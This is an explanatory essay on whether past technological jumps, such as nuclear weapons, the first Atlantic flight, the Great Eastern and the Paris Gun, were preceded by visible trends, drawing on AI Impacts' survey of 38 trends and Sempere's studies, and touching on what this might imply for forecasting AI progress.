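# Whether past technological discontinuities were preceded by visible smooth trends

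## What counts as a technological discontinuity, and what would count as warning of one?

A technological discontinuity is an advance that lifts some measure of performance far above what past progress would have led people to expect. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. In 1945, atomic bombs reached roughly 4,500 times its strength. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. In 1987, physicists found a material that superconducts (carries electricity with no resistance) at more than 90 kelvin, when the record had recently been near 30. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all three, drawing on a survey of 38 technological trends.

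Each of these jumps seems to come without warning on a graph of the record. But an aircraft builder in 1918 would have been thinking about how far a plane could fly without landing, and that distance had been growing since 1903. Whether a jump was preceded by a visible trend therefore depends on who was observing and what they were measuring.

People who think about artificial intelligence took up the question because some of them expect AI to progress rapidly and with little warning. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, they expect this partly because algorithms do not need factories. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's survey, adds in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that advanced AI arriving in a large jump would arguably come sooner than predicted, cause bigger shifts in power and be more dangerous.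 The group therefore looked for a base rate in the history of other technologies.

### Counting a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress. It takes the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate and subtracts the years that actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which progress on some measure has been running at 2 units a year and the last value, from five years ago, is 600 units. A new development then reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

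Subtracting the elapsed time matters for measures that improve irregularly. If a measure doesn't improve for a century and then makes exactly a century's worth of progress at once, the result is zero, and AI Impacts counts no discontinuity. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate discontinuities and jumps of at least 100 years large ones.

AI Impacts also considers how clear the earlier trend was, because a fourth data point that misses a line through three scattered ones is not surprising. A researcher judged case by case whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts calls the ones that passed robust discontinuities. It excludes jumps from zero, such as the first scooter of a new brand, which raises the number of such scooters from zero to one and would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around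 the development of AGI* treats these jumps as a separate phenomenon, since every measure that starts at zero must have one.

The size of a discontinuity depends on the past rate of progress, and that rate depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. Suppose, to extend the example, that the measure stood at 400 a hundred years before it reached 600. A straight line through those two values rises by 2 units a year, and the jump to 800 is a discontinuity of 95 years, as before. An exponential curve through the same values grows by about 0.41% a year, so going from 600 to 800 would take 71 years, and the discontinuity shrinks to 66 years. The difference is much larger for a bigger jump. A jump from 600 to 6,000 is a discontinuity of 2,695 years on the straight line and about 563 on the exponential. AI Impacts uses one of these two shapes unless the data very clearly follow another,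 and leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases.

In one case, fitting a different curve to the earlier data makes the jump nearly disappear. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with the Royal Navy's largest warships, the nearest long record available, it was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date (here the late 1860s), and on that curve Grace finds Brunel's ship only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola would have forecast later ships very badly, though, since by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

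Whether a discontinuity appears also depends on where the trend begins. AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records when it fits one straight line to all of them, but it finds four, of 12 to 25 years, when it fits several shorter lines. A discontinuity is also always relative to a particular measure. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

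### Steps, faster growth, and speed without a break

A discontinuity here is a step, a sudden rise in the value caused by one development, regardless of how fast progress is afterwards. A change in growth rate is a lasting change in the speed of progress, which may or may not begin with a step. The superconductor of 1987 brought both a 140-year discontinuity and a faster rise in the record temperature, from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. With the printing press, the step is hard to make out because AI Impacts' figures for book production come only every fifty or a hundred years and also jump in other centuries. The change in growth rate is clearer, as output went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

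Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and every value along the way sits on the same exponential curve. AI Impacts makes the same point about a feedback loop in which each improvement slightly speeds up the next one. No single step breaks the pattern, although people living through it might not notice the difference between this and a discontinuity.

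A smooth trend can also be hard to predict. The online essay *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* contrasts an S-shaped curve with a staircase. The S-curve has no breaks, but someone who has seen only its lower half can't tell where it will flatten out. Anyone who has seen a few even steps of the staircase can predict the next one, even though each step is a break. This matters for warning because an observer before 1919 or 1945 needed a pattern that would continue, whether or not it had gaps.

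### Where an observer could have looked

The record trend is the series of best values that any technology has achieved on the measure that jumps, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing to date. It is the least promising place to look for warning of a robust discontinuity, almost by definition, because AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if extrapolating the record would have missed it. At most, the record might offer a hint, such as faster recent progress or an upward bend like the one in warship sizes.

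The rival trend, meaning the new technology's progress before it takes the record, can show more. Aircraft held no Atlantic record before 1919 because none had made the crossing, but their range and speed were already improving. Grace suspects that rockets similarly climbed a little higher each time, starting well below the altitude record, and that people who followed only the overall record had no reason to look at rockets until they passed it.

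An enabling trend is progress in an input that the new technology depends on, such as engine power per kilogram for aircraft, or neutron multiplication for the atomic bomb (roughly, how many neutrons a pile of uranium gives back for each one that enters it). The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that anyone who wants to foresee a shift away from petrol cars should work out how expensive petrol must become, and how good batteries must become for their price, before drivers switch. An enabling trend is of little use as warning to someone who doesn't know what level it must reach.

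Theory can give warning of a discontinuity, and can sometimes give the size of the jump before anyone knows its date. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must be going fast enough at the start to cover the whole distance. By Grace's rough calculation, which ignores friction and the Earth's curvature, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. In AI Impacts' list of Atlantic crossings, the fastest aircraft before the missile managed 288 knots. So anyone who expected ballistic missiles to reach another continent could also expect the speed record to jump when they did. Theory can also mislead. Physicists took the leading theory of superconductivity, from 1957, to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

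Finally, somebody may announce the attempt in advance. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered a large cash prize for the Atlantic flight, suspended it during the First World War, and attracted many competitors after the war. Between 1857 and 1866, the promoters of the Atlantic telegraph made five attempts to lay a cable. People could learn from such publicity roughly when a jump might come, but very little about whether it would. The 1858 cable worked for about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

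### A slow record and a fast rival

An invented example shows how smooth trends can produce a jump. Ships hold the speed record for crossing an ocean 1,800 miles wide. The record is 100 units in year 0 and rises by 1 unit a year. Aircraft start at 20 units and gain 5 a year, while their range starts at zero and grows by 40 miles a year. Aircraft can first cross the ocean in year 45, when their speed is 245 units and the ship record is 145, so the record jumps by 100 units.

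| Year | Ship speed | Aircraft speed | Aircraft range (miles) | Record if any aircraft counts | Record if aircraft must cross the ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 70 | 400 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 800 | 120 | 120 |
| 30 | 130 | 170 | 1,200 | 170 | 130 |
| 44 | 144 | 240 | 1,760 | 240 | 144 |
| 45 | 145 | 245 | 1,800 | 245 | 245 |

If the record is open to any vehicle over any distance, aircraft take it over just after year 20, when the two speeds are equal. The record then climbs by 5 units a year where it used to climb by 1. That is a corner, a change in growth rate with no step. In year 21 the record is 125, five years' worth of the old progress in one year, so the discontinuity is only 4 years. (Gaps in the data can make a corner look like a step. If nobody set a record between year 20 and year 24, the same arithmetic would give 16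 years, enough for a moderate discontinuity.)

Now suppose that only ocean crossings count. The 1,800 miles are then a threshold, a value that the new technology must pass before it works at all or counts in the record. Aircraft overtake ships in year 20 as before, but their extra speed does not count for another 25 years. In year 45 their range reaches 1,800 miles, and the record goes from 144 to 245 in a single year. That is 101 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 100 years, even though nothing about aircraft changed abruptly in year 45.

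The size of the jump depends on how long aircraft are faster than ships before they can cross the ocean. Aircraft gain 4 units a year on ships, so a 25-year wait produces a jump of 100 units, equal to a century of progress for ships. If the ocean had been only 600 miles wide, aircraft would have crossed it in year 15 at 95 units, when they were still slower than ships. There would have been no jump, only faster progress from year 20, when aircraft overtook ships. If the growth in range had halved after year 10, aircraft would have crossed in year 80 instead of year 45, and the jump would have been 240 years of ship progress. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the date by 35 years but right that a large jump was coming.

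A threshold can come from a technology's usefulness as well as from the rules of a record. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until one of them can reach the next island. It also argues that such thresholds need not make value for money jump. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, makers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. Bullet speed might leap from 100 to 500 metres a second, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as a theory with little evidence, mainly the case of nuclear weapons. If it is right, unusually heavy spending to improve a measure that has so far improved slowly would be a sign that somebody expects a threshold.

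### Whose notice?

Notice is the time between the first evidence that a jump is likely and the jump itself, and it depends on who is observing. In the invented example, members of the public who follow only the ocean record have no notice. In year 10, a specialist who knows the speeds, the range and the width of the ocean can work out when the jump will happen and how large it will be. That gives 35 years of notice if the trend lines stay straight. A more cautious specialist who waits for aircraft to overtake ships has 25 years. The builders may know still more, such as the range of a machine that nobody outside the workshop has seen.

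Secrecy widens these gaps. As readers of Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) discussed, a jump depends on what the best-informed people in a field can do. Outsiders may not learn of that until afterwards, though some try to find out sooner. The National Academies' *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a report on American intelligence, says that during the Cold War the United States often anticipated sudden advances in enemy capabilities early enough to counter them, though the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was a surprise.

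People can also have evidence and not act on it. Yudkowsky recounts a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing about it, even once they were coughing. In follow-up trials, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

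## How often did records jump in the AI Impacts survey, and what did they look like before?

The AI Impacts survey began as a search for large discontinuities and the circumstances in which they arise, and its counts describe what that search found. The researchers did not try to establish how often technologies jump in general, which would have required a well-defined class of measures with good data for all of them.

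### How the researchers chose 38 trends

Several people worked on the survey between 2015 and 2019, collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They found these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each one they examined, they looked for a measure with historical data. For the cotton gin, which strips the seeds out of raw cotton, that could be the weight of cotton one worker cleans in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

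People nominated these trends because they expected a jump, so AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The researchers left out many suggestions because they found no data for them. They also avoided measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, that would jump for uninteresting reasons.

The researchers judged the shape and length of the past trend anew at each data point, and calculated the rate of progress from the first and last values in that stretch. After a jump, they kept the old, slower trend as their forecast and switched to a faster one only if a second jump followed. One burst of progress can therefore count as two discontinuities. For example, the Egyptian pyramids of Djoser and Meidum were built a few decades apart, and each counts as a jump of more than a thousand years of progress in the height of the tallest structure.

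### 88 jumps and ten events

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large and 20 were robust, but only 14 were both.

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The 88 discontinuities come from 63 events, and the 14 large robust ones from ten, because one event can break several records at once. The 1919 flight counts as a jump in both passenger speed and military payload speed. Djoser's pyramid counts three times, in height trends that are identical until long afterwards. The 32% figure therefore depends partly on how many versions of a measure the researchers included. Nine of the 21 case studies contain a large robust discontinuity.

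On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities, but together these account for 14% of total progress in the average trend. In trends that had at least one, they make up 4.9% of new data points and 38% of progress. A rate per year is harder to interpret. Large robust discontinuities came at about 0.1% per year, averaged across trends, but when AI Impacts pools every year of every trend, the rate for discontinuities is only around 0.02%, because some trends start with thousands of years of poor data.

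These are the ten events, in date order. The last column shows the size of each jump if an exponential curve is fitted to the same data.

| Event | Year | Record that jumped | Size in the survey (years) | Size on an exponential curve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | about 200 |
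| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 | about 400 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | about 12 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of any object | 227 | about 60 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and payloads | 351 | about 100 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | about 54 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |
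| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | about 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | about 33 |

Measured against an exponential curve, five of the ten jumps represent less than a century of progress, but none represents less than ten years. The second telegraph cable's jump shrinks the most because its curve runs through the first cable's speed, which was already an enormous leap. That curve is a poor forecast, as is the missile's, which rests on a handful of aircraft records from 1937 to 1945. The curves for the Paris Gun and the bridge are harder to dismiss because the earlier data go back about a century. Someone who expected steady percentage growth would still have been surprised by these two jumps, which were worth about half a century of progress at that rate.

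Five other events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. They were the iron-hulled warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the British research aircraft Fairey Delta 2 (1956), metal pellets shot into space (1957), and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai (2009).

Grace thinks that more checking would change many details. She would not be surprised if one or two entries on the list of robust events changed, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. For example, her account puts the altitude record before the Paris Gun at around one mile, but the survey's own table has a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803. The 227-year figure is based on a German gun whose shells could reach about 17 kilometres by 1914. Much of the data on ships, bridges and tall buildings comes from Wikipedia. AI Impacts says in *Historic trends in bridge span length* that it did not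 check the accuracy of Wikipedia's bridge figures.

### A smooth record was a condition of entry

The list of ten is not good evidence that large jumps tend to interrupt smooth trends, because a discontinuity needed a reasonably clear earlier record to count as robust. The other 25 large discontinuities did not meet that requirement.

Some of the jumps that Grace did not count as robust were very large. In 1943, argon flashes, which are very bright and brief, beat earlier artificial lights by roughly 1,000 years of progress. Balloons beat earlier altitude records by 1,032 years of progress in 1784 and by 1,693 years in 1803. Grace judged the earlier data too short or too sparse to show what should have come next. In other cases the earlier record had barely moved, so almost any gain looks huge. For nearly four thousand years, nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid. At that pace,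 the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built. It was 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time, which had been changing faster, and Grace counts only the 54-year jump as robust.

The choice of measure can also remove a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) counts only heights that people reached, including mountaineers. On this measure, the large balloon jumps disappear, as does the jump from the Paris Gun's shells. The only remaining discontinuity of more than ten years since 1800 is Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight, a 23-year jump.

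Even among the ten, the earlier trends are not equally clear. Grace counts a jump from a ragged record as robust if the jump is big enough. Before Djoser's pyramid, the record height rose from five metres to thirteen over about seven thousand years, based on very few structures. She doubts the thirteen-metre figure, which is for the Anu Ziggurat, a stepped platform in Mesopotamia, because she thinks the temple on top may have been about as tall again. If so, Djoser's pyramid would still be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. The history of bridge spans is uneven throughout, and only the George Washington Bridge seems to her clearly out of line.

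A smooth record before a jump is weak evidence that anything was visible in advance. Explosives had a steady record before nuclear weapons, and the ratings of chess programs rose steadily for over thirty years without any jump. The smoothness of the two curves alone gave no reason to expect a jump in one and not the other.

### Which trends jumped more often

The AI Impacts researchers consistently described 20 of the trends as linear or exponential. Ten others sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential, and all ten had at least one discontinuity. The 20 consistent trends were about half as likely to have one. The data for the remaining trends were usually too thin to show a shape, and the researchers found no discontinuities in those trends.

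This doesn't show that an irregular history is a warning sign of a jump, because the researchers classified the trends using their whole history, including the jumps, and reconsidered each trend's shape at every new data point. A discontinuity can itself make a trend that looked linear look exponential. To test whether irregularity comes before jumps, one would need to classify each trend using only the data from before its first jump, which Grace doesn't report doing. Ten of the 20 consistent trends also had discontinuities, so a consistent history did little to rule out a jump.

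Sharp changes in growth rate were much more closely associated with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The flight speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year afterwards. The record for the brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the argon flash, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, mostly through lasers.

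This helps someone who has just seen a jump and wants to know what comes next, but it doesn't help anyone predict the first jump, because the two events happen together. There are also exceptions. Pyramid builders raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and it then stayed there for thousands of years.

The kind of measure mattered too. The researchers separated measures of products that people use, such as ships, from technical measures, such as the energy of a particle beam. They also separated measures of features, which are good to have but not the main purpose, from measures of how well a thing does its job. Ship size is a product feature, while the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day is close to the purpose of a cotton gin.

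| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend | Share of trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

Trends in the size of some object had more than five discontinuities each. Product features may have shown more jumps than other measures partly because they are easy to measure, which made the researchers more likely to choose them and more able to find jumps in them. Grace also asks whether jumps come more easily in measures that few people are trying to maximise, which is plausible. A shipbuilder, for example, usually wants a profitable ship. If ships grow only as fast as trade requires, someone may be able to build a much larger one at any time. Where many firms compete to improve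 the same quality, they will already have made the easy gains.

Grace suggests that the 1957 pellets would have been less surprising to someone who had followed a rival trend, liquid-fuelled rockets. The survey counts jumps in the records themselves, not how often such a trend was visible. Working out whether one was visible requires the history of each case.

### Famous technologies that left the record smooth

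Several technologies with a reputation for being revolutionary produced no large jump in the measures that AI Impacts checked. Penicillin is the clearest example. The researchers expected it to show up in the history of syphilis, one of its main early uses, but found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015 or cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use. Among patients who completed treatment, penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug. Its advantage was that patients could tolerate it. The researchers also found no clear jump in the overall burden of treatment, including its unpleasantness, because treatment was already improving radically. Shortly before, doctors had been using mercury and deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

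Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin put the amount of cotton cleaned per worker only 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend, and the data are doubtful. Two obscure earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to have jumped more than a thousand years ahead, though the researchers may be missing the steps that led up to them. American cotton production seems to have been growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

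In telecommunications, whether a discontinuity appears depends on the measure. The bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the amount of information a line can carry by the distance it can carry it, rose across all technologies from 1840 to 2015 without a discontinuity of more than ten years. So did the total capacity of Atlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, although cable makers changed from copper to optical fibre around 1980. But the speed of a short message across the Atlantic had two discontinuities of more than a thousand years. A hundred-mile land line can raise the bandwidth-distance product, but a cable can't speed up Atlantic messages until it spans the ocean.

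Particle accelerators are among the smoothest cases. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in particle energy, the energy available in a collision, or the Lorentz factor, which describes how close the particles come to the speed of light.

The two trends in artificial intelligence were smooth as well. The highest rating the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave a chess program each year shows no discontinuity from 1984 to 2018. Grace writes that the curve is so regular that a point in 2008, four years ahead of trend, stands out. The other trend is the error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the wave of deep learning, won by a wide margin in 2012, but AI Impacts puts it less than ten years ahead of earlier progress.

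The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it sounds. AlexNet can be compared with only two earlier contests, whose winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. If errors had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, they would have reached zero in less than 11 years, so even a perfect program in 2012 would have been slightly less than the ten years ahead of trend needed to count as a discontinuity. The researchers also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such ceiling, and still got less than ten years. But measuring leads in calendar years sets a high bar for a field that moves this fast. A lead of three or four years in image recognition may have mattered more to the people working on it than a lead of thirty in bridge building. Both records also end early, in 2012 and 2018, so they are not evidence about today's language models.

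### Four jumps that began with a decision to build big

Only four of the ten events came from somebody deciding to make a familiar kind of object far larger, or far longer in reach, than anyone had before: Djoser's pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun. To predict jumps like these, it is more useful to know whether builders already had the means and whether anybody knew of the plan than to extrapolate a trend.

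The Pyramid of Djoser developed from the mastaba, a flat-topped rectangular tomb in which earlier Egyptians buried important people. Djoser's builders stacked six of these, each smaller than the one below, to a height of about 62 metres. Stacking them in stone at this scale was new. Kevin Muldoon's *A History of the World's Tallest Structures*, a personal blog, says construction lasted 19 years, from 2667 to 2648 BC, but those are also common dates for Djoser's reign, so the real building time may have been shorter.

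Nobody now knows which plans were public, but the project was so large that anyone near Saqqara could have seen the record coming for years before the top stones were laid. The jump was also a sign of others to come. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), the pharaoh Sneferu built three more major pyramids a few decades later, and their different designs reflect engineering failures as well as advances. The Great Pyramid came after the builders had learned from these full-size mistakes.

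Brunel wanted the *Great Eastern* to carry enough coal for very long routes, along with passengers and cargo. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) reports that it could take 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. Iron made the ship possible. Wooden hulls had reached their limit at around 340 feet, and the longest wooden warships of the time, at 335 feet, strained so much that their seams opened. The largest ship afloat three years earlier, the liner *Persia*, was already iron, but it was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. The *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long and about six times the volume of any other ship.

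In tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, the Great Eastern's lead of about 400 years over the trend in warships shrinks to 11 years if the trend is a hyperbola, which fits the warships better. But the shorter lead is weak evidence that she was close to the trend, because no ship in 1858, whatever its size, could have been more than 11 years ahead of that curve. The researchers found that one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in a nearly straight line, which would reach zero, and so give ships of infinite size, in about 1869.

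The jump looks smaller when measured by length, because a ship with six times the volume needs to be only about 1.8 times as long if it keeps its proportions. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who ran his own study of jumps in technology, reports in *Discontinuous Progress* that Brunel's ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors and remained the longest for 41 years.

The *Great Eastern* hardly stood out from one trend, that of Brunel's own ships. *The Evolution of Size*, a page on the enthusiasts' website The Great Ocean Liners, lists his three big steamships with their completion dates. The *Great Western* (1838) measured 1,340 gross tons, the *Great Britain* (1845) 3,270 and the *Great Eastern* (1860) 18,915. An exponential curve through the first two reaches about 22,000 tons by 1860, slightly more than the *Great Eastern* measured, while a straight line reaches only about 7,400.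 Two ships are far too few to establish a trend, and nobody in 1845 could have known that Brunel would find the money for another. Still, someone who followed the most ambitious builder would have been less surprised by the *Great Eastern* than someone who followed warships.

The Great Eastern was built openly on the bank of the Thames in London, starting in 1854, four years before her launch. But people could not easily judge whether the ship made sense. Her first American voyage took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, and her holds never filled. AI Impacts attributes the jump to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions, which would explain why the record did not keep rising afterward. Her next owners used her to lay the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866, which is another jump on the list.

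The public had the clearest notice of the jump made by the **George Washington Bridge**. New York and New Jersey needed a road crossing over the Hudson, and STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* dates Ammann's design to 1924. The Port of New York Authority had set up a division to build such bridges, and the US War Department approved a central span of about 3,500 feet. The bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 3,501 feet, while the previous record, set in 1929, was 1,850 feet. So for about seven years, anybody who read about the plans could have known the size of the jump almost to the foot, even while the record was still rising slowly.

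Engineers already knew how to hang a road from cables, but Ammann relied on a new idea to make the length affordable. Long suspension bridges normally had stiff trusses along their sides, and their decks were about 1/60 as thick as the span was long. Ammann followed deflection theory, under which a long deck needs less stiffness because its own weight holds it steady, and his deck's thickness was only about 1/350 of the span. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge*, the more flexible design saved nearly $10 million. The bridge's date and size were public, and the only real question was whether it would stand, because engineers had not yet confirmed the theory at such a length. The record kept rising afterwards, with the Golden Gate Bridge reaching 4,200 feet in 1937.

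The German army built the Paris Gun during the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells climbed to about 25 miles, or 42 kilometres. Grace says she doesn't have much idea why it went so much higher than earlier guns. Armies may have been able to build such a gun for some time but not thought it worth doing. The payload was small, the barrel wore out quickly and the aim was good enough only for targets the size of a city. The Germans accepted these drawbacks because they wanted to frighten Parisians. If so, the altitude record before 1918 reflected what armies wanted from their guns more than what gunmakers could do.

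Before anybody had built the gun, a German planner who had chosen the target could have worked out that the altitude record would fall, and roughly by how much. If one ignores air resistance, a shell needs the least speed to cover a given distance when fired at 45 degrees, and it then rises to a quarter of that distance. A range of 75 miles implies a height of about 19 miles (30 kilometres), when the record was about 17. The gun fired more steeply than 45 degrees, so its shells went higher still.

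People outside the German army had no such chance, because the weapon was a military secret until it fired. They could not learn much from it afterwards either, because the Germans dismantled the guns before withdrawing and never handed over the complete one that the Treaty of Versailles required.

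## Do other studies of technological change find the same?

The AI Impacts survey can't show how common large jumps are, because its researchers asked people to nominate examples. Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who measured how long the *Great Eastern* held the record for length, saw the same weakness in his own work. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he warns that he heard about the ship because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such jumps happen. He suggests working through one of Wikipedia's lists of sciences or branches of engineering instead.

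### Fifty technologies from a list

Sempere later did much the same himself with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably didn't choose entries for their jumps. The technologies include aviation, nuclear technology, candles, condoms and roller coasters. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He rated the jumps in 12 technologies, or 24% of the list, as big.

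This approach can include technologies that lack a long run of figures, which AI Impacts had to leave out. But "big" has no definite size, since Sempere did not calculate years of progress for these cases. He also suspects that his interest in jumps leads him to see too many of them. The list also has some odd entries, such as perpetual motion machines, which have no performance to improve.

AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 32% of its trends. Sempere compared his figure with this by guessing that a third of his 12 technologies would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. He thinks the test excludes real jumps that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

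A member of the AI Impacts team replied that this might still be too high. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 subjects, and Sempere had marked seven of those as plausibly big jumps. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of those seven, all large and robust. That is more than the third that Sempere assumed, and it would raise his estimate from four technologies to about five. But some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields containing many technologies. Sempere counts a field as having jumped if even one technology in it did, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

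Sempere checked this by sorting his list into 21 broad entries and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps appeared in 24% of each group, whereas they should be more common among the broad entries if the objection is right. But that is only five broad cases and seven narrower ones, and Sempere did the sorting himself, so he could easily have missed a real difference.

Sempere also estimated an annual rate. The average wait from a technology's first mention to its first big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, close to the AI Impacts figure. But some of these technologies have very long histories, and apart from printing in 1450, the earliest big jump in his data is the petroleum industry's in 1850. So he excluded printing and counted from 1750, or later for technologies that began later. The average wait for the remaining 11 was then 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. This higher rate applies only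 to technologies that did jump, because the calculation leaves out the years in which the others didn't. Sempere multiplies it by his estimate of a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, which brings the overall rate back to about 0.1% a year. These 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, so the average is little help in predicting when a jump will happen.

For artificial intelligence, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity, arriving at perhaps 2% a year. He says he did not make this adjustment in a principled way.

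One commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging risk. The commenter argued that someone who searches the archives long enough can always find a number that rose smoothly before an event, even if the few specialists watching it had no idea what it would lead to. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for other large groups, such as whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs.

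Sempere replied that he had not smoothed anything over. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, but it improved so fast that he still counted it as a discontinuity. The engineers who built each version could see a trend that German submarine crews could not, and the submarines became much less effective once their enemies used radar.

### Around the world on two scales

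Sempere's earlier work also covers the record time for travelling around the world, where he finds four discontinuities. He estimates the size of each one twice, first assuming the record falls by a fixed amount each year and then assuming it falls by a fixed percentage.

| Year | What changed | Size with a fixed yearly amount (years) | Size with a fixed yearly percentage (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
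| 1586 | First two expeditions to later ones | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Big expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Ships to aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's orbit | 1 | 27.5 |

Because this record falls, the exponential curve makes every jump larger here, whereas it made most of the AI Impacts jumps smaller. An exponential curve through a rising record gets steeper, so it reaches a high value sooner than a straight line does. Through a falling record it flattens out, so it reaches a very low value later. Gagarin cut the time from about 33 hours to 108 minutes. A straight line through the earlier aircraft records was heading for zero and would have got there within a few years.

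Sempere trusts the 1931 figure most, because his data are good only from 1870 to 1961. He also looked at crossing times for Atlantic liners from 1833 to 1952 and found no discontinuities. Ships improved steadily, aircraft overtook them, and then a rocket overtook the aircraft. He points out that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships.

### Long pauses and sudden steps

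Management researchers have studied abrupt technical change for decades, but they use the word "discontinuity" differently. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's 1986 paper covers airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they describe major technical changes as altering an industry much as in punctuated equilibrium, where short bursts of change interrupt long stable periods. They define a discontinuity by its effect on firms. It need not be decades ahead of any trend, so their cases can't be added to the counts above.

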